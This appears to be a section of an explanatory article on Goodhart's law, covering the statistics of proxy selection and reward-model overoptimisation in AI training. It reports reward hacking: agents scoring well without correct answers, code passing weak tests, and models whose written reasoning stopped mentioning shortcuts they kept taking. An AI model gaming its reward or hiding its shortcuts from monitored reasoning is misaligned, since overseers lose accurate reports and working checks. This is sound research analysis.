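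If a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, selecting for a high proxy is never worse for the goal, on average, than choosing at random. For any given error, setting a minimum on the proxy also sets a minimum on the goal, which can't lower the goal's average. Selection can do worse than random choice in this model only if the error depends on the goal.

### When the error depends on the goal

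Several readers thought that this is the usual situation and that independence is implausible. One argued that people worry about proxies because a proxy can be accurate in familiar circumstances and meaningless in others. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. Likewise, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally informative, but not if the proposal is superhumanly clever manipulation. These errors don't resemble random noise added to the truth.

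Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption. In their post, they noted that more complicated plans tend both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, which is a reason to expect the assumption to fail. In the discussion, they defended it as a reasonable starting point because whatever causes the most extreme errors, such as tricking a person into typing a huge number into the rating box, probably has little to do with how good a plan is. They also expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions. By 2024, however, Kwa and colleagues wrote that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and that the obvious ways of weakening it make the light-tailed result false.

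In one counterexample, the goal is standard normal and the proxy is the goal plus an error. When the goal lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. Otherwise there is no error. As selection gets harder, the expected goal stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error had the same distribution at every value of the goal. This happens even though the error is light-tailed and always averages zero, and the proxy looks better than one with the same error everywhere. To score 20, a case needs either a goal of 20 or a goal between −1 and 1 with an error of about 19 to 21. The first is 20 standard deviations out and the second only about 10, so nearly all the cases that pass have goals between −1 and 1.

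Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected goal at 0, but it is 1. Among cases with goal values between −1 and 1, those with higher values need less error to pass the cutoff. Because the error is normal, this advantage becomes overwhelming as the cutoff rises, and the selected cases concentrate just below 1. Their main point still holds, because the expected goal stops growing. Removing the error from the best cases does harm because it also removes the overestimates that would have let them compete with mediocre cases.

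Selection can also do unlimited harm even if the proxy is right on average at every value of the goal. In an example from Thomas and Kwa, positive and negative goal values are equally common, and large values of either sign are exponentially rarer. The proxy is exactly right for positive values. For a negative value g, a coin flip decides whether the proxy is far too high, at g², or too low by the same amount. A case can then score 25 with a goal value of 25 or with a goal value of −5 and a coin flip that raises the proxy, and the second is far more common. With a cutoff of 25, almost every selected case has a goal value of −5 or lower. The average is about −6, and it falls further as the cutoff rises.

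In that example the errors are larger for worse cases, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal can fall without limit even when the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every goal value. This can happen if the error's tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Comparing the error's mean and variance between good and bad cases would not reveal the problem.

Their simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows how such an error might arise. Users have a fixed preference, but what they have already watched gradually shifts what they ask for. The proxy is an estimate of users' satisfaction that understates how easily they get hooked. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, the same as in the hiring example. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy value had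 only 986. The researchers don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 guarantees very little about the option that scores highest on the proxy.

### Extremal Goodhart

In the cases so far, the proxy has diverged from the goal because of the proxy's error. In extremal Goodhart, another of Garrabrant's four categories, the relationship between the two breaks down. People learn this relationship from ordinary cases, and it may no longer hold at extreme proxy values. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. Height generally helps in basketball, but Wadlow's came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

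Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In "model insufficiency", the same rule applies everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only in the range people have observed. Suppose the benefit of x hours of training is x − x²/20, and the proxy is simply the number of hours. Up to two hours, the proxy is off by at most 10%. But the true benefit peaks at ten hours and falls to zero at twenty, while the proxy keeps rising.

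In a "change in regime", the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. For example, wind speed increases with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold and the proxy plus a different constant above it. If the second constant is lower, the goal drops at the threshold but then rises again, so stricter selection could eventually make up the loss. The goal stops growing altogether only if the relationship above the threshold is flat or slopes downwards.

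In Garrabrant's mathematical example, selecting harder eventually lowers the goal. The proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but only points within a certain distance of the centre are possible. Say both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the maximum distance is 5. At first the expected goal is 0.8 times the proxy. That line reaches the boundary at a proxy value of about 3.9, and slightly before then the average goal levels off at about 2.7. At a proxy value of 4.5 the boundary limits the goal to at most 2.2, and at 5 the goal has to be 0. Someone who picks the case with the highest proxy from a hundred or a thousand would see the goal improve as the pool grows, but with a large enough pool the chosen case has a proxy near 5 and a goal near 0.

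The downward bend at high proxy values already exists in the whole population, so it isn't Berkson's effect. In the hospital example, selection created an association between two diseases that were unrelated in the population. Here, selecting on the proxy only moves attention to the bend. The expected goal at a proxy value of 4.5 is the same whether or not anyone discards the lower scores. Collider bias could be involved if the cases outside the boundary had existed and something had removed them, because the boundary itself would then be a form of selection on both variables. In Garrabrant's example, however, those cases are impossible.

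Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, regards extremal failures as mistakes that can be avoided by watching for changes in the relationship between proxy and goal, and by checking results independently before moving far outside the range of past data. The boundary example suggests that this is harder than it sounds, because fewer than one case in 20,000 has a proxy value above 3.9, so even a large dataset might contain no sign of the change. Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies in unfamiliar territory. One method is quantilization, which means choosing at random from a top fraction of the options. This also helps against heavy-tailed errors. In the table above, a random choice from the top 3% is far better than the highest scorer out of a million.

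### Correlations that an adversary exploits

In the adversary model from the previous section, an agent's metric is its own goal multiplied by X, the error in a regulator's proxy. The regulator's selection makes the agent's metric and goal positively correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant name the model after Campbell's law, the observation that people corrupt an indicator once others base decisions on it. The model looks more like Berkson's paradox than extremal Goodhart does.

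Strictly speaking, this isn't collider bias either, because the agent's goal has no influence on which cases the regulator selects. The selection therefore opens no new path between that goal and the agent's metric, but it does raise the average of X. If X is independent of the agent's goal, the covariance between the agent's goal and its metric (the correlation before scaling) equals the variance of the goal times the average of X. If the agent's goal also averages zero, and the regulator's metric behaves like the hiring test with normal errors, keeping the top 1% raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.89.

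The same formula shows that the correlation starts at zero only if X has a mean of zero. The paper allows X to be normal with any mean, which is too general. If X has a positive mean, the agent's metric is already positively correlated with its goal before the regulator acts.

Collider bias does arise if the agent selects first. Its metric is the product of its goal and X, and so a common effect of both. The product is high when both are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so the two become positively correlated in the agent's shortlist, although they were independent before. The regulator then picks the cases with the highest scores, which favours high values of X, and on this shortlist those are the cases that serve the agent's goal.

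## Measured divergence of proxy and goal in AI training

Developers of AI chatbots have much the same problem as the employer with the test. They want good answers, but people can judge only a small share of what a model writes. So they train a reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the one a person preferred, until it tends to score the preferred answers higher. Its score is the proxy, and the goal is the quality people would find in the answer if they judged it themselves.

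Developers can optimise against this score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so this is selection, and the collider argument applies directly. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself (the "policy") so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The trained model writes new answers instead of selecting from the original model's, so the relationship between proxy and goal can change.

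For both methods, the usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes an answer than the reference policy does, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n this is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### The gold-score experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

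With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero, α sets how fast it rises, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, then declines more slowly than the best-of-n curve.

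Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and a higher peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

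Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because some changes to a policy increase it without affecting either score. At equal proxy scores the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Regressional Goodhart with a normal error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under it the goal always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where extra length helps.

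In best-of-n, increasing n only shifts the choice towards higher-ranked answers from an unchanged reference policy. The gold score can therefore fall only if, for at least some prompts, the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than those ranked slightly lower. As in Garrabrant's boundary example, this decline in quality at the top exists before any selection, so collider bias doesn't create it.

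The main limitation is that the labels come from the gold model instead of people, so the experiments leave out human labeling errors, such as preferring answers that only look right.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Some training methods learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements of which answers were better as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the difference between the two formulas.

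Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and applied best-of-n within these pools. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so squaring the amount of data multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R-squared of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

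Their theory treats optimisation as choosing among independent, normally distributed options using preference data. The achievable gain in the goal is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pC)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the goal, K the KL divergence from the reference policy, C the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further can't raise this limit. Beyond that point, the goal would level off if the proxy were the best possible estimate of it given the data. It would fall only if the proxy systematically overrated some answers.

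Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives every answer in the pool a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Exponential tilting is the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In theory, then, reinforcement learning can be a soft form of selection from the reference policy's answers, and the collider argument would apply to it too. However, they didn't train a policy, and real training may not reach the ideal solution. It can also produce answers that no practical pool would contain. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach a divergence of 10 nats, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7.

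*Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a fixed pool of answers to estimate the average true value at each proxy rank, and uses that estimate to warn when the n in best-of-n is getting too large. If u is an answer's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest, best-of-n gives that rank a weight of nuⁿ⁻¹. The average true value at each rank therefore determines the result for every n, without any assumption about the tails of the error.

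### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, to keep the two close. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that the result may depend on training settings. Kwa and colleagues, whose theorem on heavy-tailed errors appeared in the previous section, also proved that such a penalty can fail completely.

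A very rare event adds little to the KL divergence, even if its reward is enormous. Suppose the chance that the proxy exceeds x is 1/x³ under the reference policy. A new policy could produce answers with scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average proxy score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, less than that from picking the better of two answers. If the policy instead produces scores above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. With a standard normal proxy, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

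The average proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the policy stays arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If the goal is light-tailed, a policy that close can't be much better than the reference policy on the goal, whether or not the goal and the error are independent. If both are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected goal without limit.

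The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty. They think the bad outcome is likely if developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy could then raise its proxy score more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

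To test whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked approximately normally distributed. An outlier made the larger model's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but the chatbot's texts are the more relevant test. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would create a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chatbot's normal output. Picking the best of 1.7 million answers would create roughly the same divergence, and the average reward would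 rise by only 0.02 from using the sequence that often.

So heavy tails probably don't explain the falling gold scores, which makes the extremal explanation more plausible. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from two fairly small models and Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the whole score rather than of the error. They expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

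### A correlation that holds under the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal over the ordinary range of behaviour they have in mind. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

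They describe reward hacking as a breakdown of the correlation between proxy and goal, but the formal definition depends on the average true reward. The average is the better test because range restriction can weaken the correlation even while the average value of the goal rises, as in the hiring example.

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is also stricter than the one in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which counts any fall in the true reward from its peak while the proxy and the divergence keep rising. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, hacking begins at the peak by the looser definition, but by the stricter one it begins only at twice the peak's distance from the initial policy, where the gain in true reward has disappeared.

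The main theorem gives a minimum for the true reward. It uses the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which is the average over the new policy's cases of how many times more common each case has become, minus 1. With gains in standard deviations under the reference policy:

goal gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The proof is short. Under the reference policy, the proxy equals r times the goal plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal and has variance 1 − r². Changing how often each case occurs can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the goal.

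The theorem covers both selection and changed behaviour, as long as the new policy does nothing that has zero probability under the reference policy. Its guarantee is weak because it is so general. For the hiring test, where r is 0.8, it guarantees an average ability of at least 0.25 when the employer keeps the top half, while the true average with normal errors is 0.64. When the employer keeps only the top 10%, the theorem does not guarantee any gain, although the true gain is 1.40.

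The bound suggests two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace the KL divergence with χ², which penalizes large increases in the frequency of rare cases much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million cut the KL penalty from 0.15 to 0.0003, but it would raise the χ² penalty from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

The other change is to compare how often each policy ends up in each situation (its "occupancy measure"), as well as what it does there. A policy that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes similar actions, but the patients' glucose levels can drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, this comparison is the same as comparing actions alone.

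Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The optimised self-driving cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramp stuck. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and in a glucose simulator it prioritised saving money on insulin. A chatbot experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the goal. In a simple grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered.

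| True reward (higher is better) | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
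| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The proxy correlated with the goal under every reference policy, but optimising it without a penalty always did worse on the goal than the reference policy. Optimisation changed how cases were produced, because it led to cars stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

The χ² penalty on occupancy beat the usual KL penalty in all five experiments. The gain was large for glucose, but for the chatbot it was smaller than the spread between training runs. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on occupancy of situations alone scored −10.24, better than the χ² penalty. The figures are for each method's best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. The larger reward model in the chatbot experiment was also imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation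 could exploit it too, so they didn't train on it directly.

### Recent reinforcement learning runs

Newer training often replaces the learned reward model with checklists or automatic tests, but the proxy and the goal still diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded models for meeting the criteria in a rubric and separately tracked a gold score on unfamiliar questions. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. These scores have an upper limit, so the theorem on heavy-tailed rewards can't explain the decline.

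*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to answer questions by searching. Its reward included separate points for searching a lot, giving citations that looked well grounded and using the right format. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent could earn those points without answering correctly, much as a student with a weak verbal score can reach the minimum total for admission through a high maths score. Unlike admission, which doesn't change students' scores, training changed the agent's behaviour.

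Both studies show that training made the policy worse, but neither shows how much of the decline would also have occurred if best-of-n had been used on the original model to reach the same proxy score. A fixed pool of answers also isn't enough to predict what reinforcement learning will do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient, the predominant type of reinforcement learning for language models, and finds that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful. An error's effect depends on the combination of reward, initial policy and learning algorithm.

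Counting hacks doesn't distinguish selection from changed behaviour either. In coding tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a solution that scores high on the tests used in training but low on a separate gold test suite. Selecting the top-scoring solutions from an unchanged model would also turn up hacks, because some bad programs pass weak tests by luck. The paper therefore also measures whether the model can predict which solutions will pass the tests and identify a way to exploit them.

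### Training on written reasoning at Google

A case from Google raises the same question about mix and behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the effect of training on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The goal is fewer shortcuts, but not mentioning them in the reasoning can then become part of the proxy. Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

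That share could rise simply because openly discussed shortcuts became rarer. The table starts from 1,000 shortcuts and, holding the number of tasks fixed, shows what the final share would imply under three assumptions.

| | Openly discussed | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |
| End, if silent shortcuts stayed constant | 196 | 112 | 308 |
| End, if discussed shortcuts fell by 61% | 346 | 198 | 544 |
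| End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% | 801 | 459 | 1,260 |

The mix alone could explain the change only if discussed shortcuts had fallen by 78%. If either of Google's other two figures is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, silent ones became more common, by a factor of between about 1.8 and 4.1. The total rose by one figure and fell by the other, probably because one is a count of words and the other a count of features of solutions. The increase in silent shortcuts therefore looks real, but its size is very uncertain.

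The second row of the table shows what selection alone would produce. Discarding answers that both take a shortcut and mention it leaves a higher share of silent shortcuts among the remaining answers, although no answer has changed. Reinforcement learning can also make the model take silent shortcuts more often. It may do this by teaching the model to leave out a mention it would otherwise have made, or by favouring kinds of shortcut that it seldom mentioned before training. Google's totals don't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so by giving the same tasks to the models from before and after training and comparing how often each mentions the same kind of shortcut. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in open discussion.
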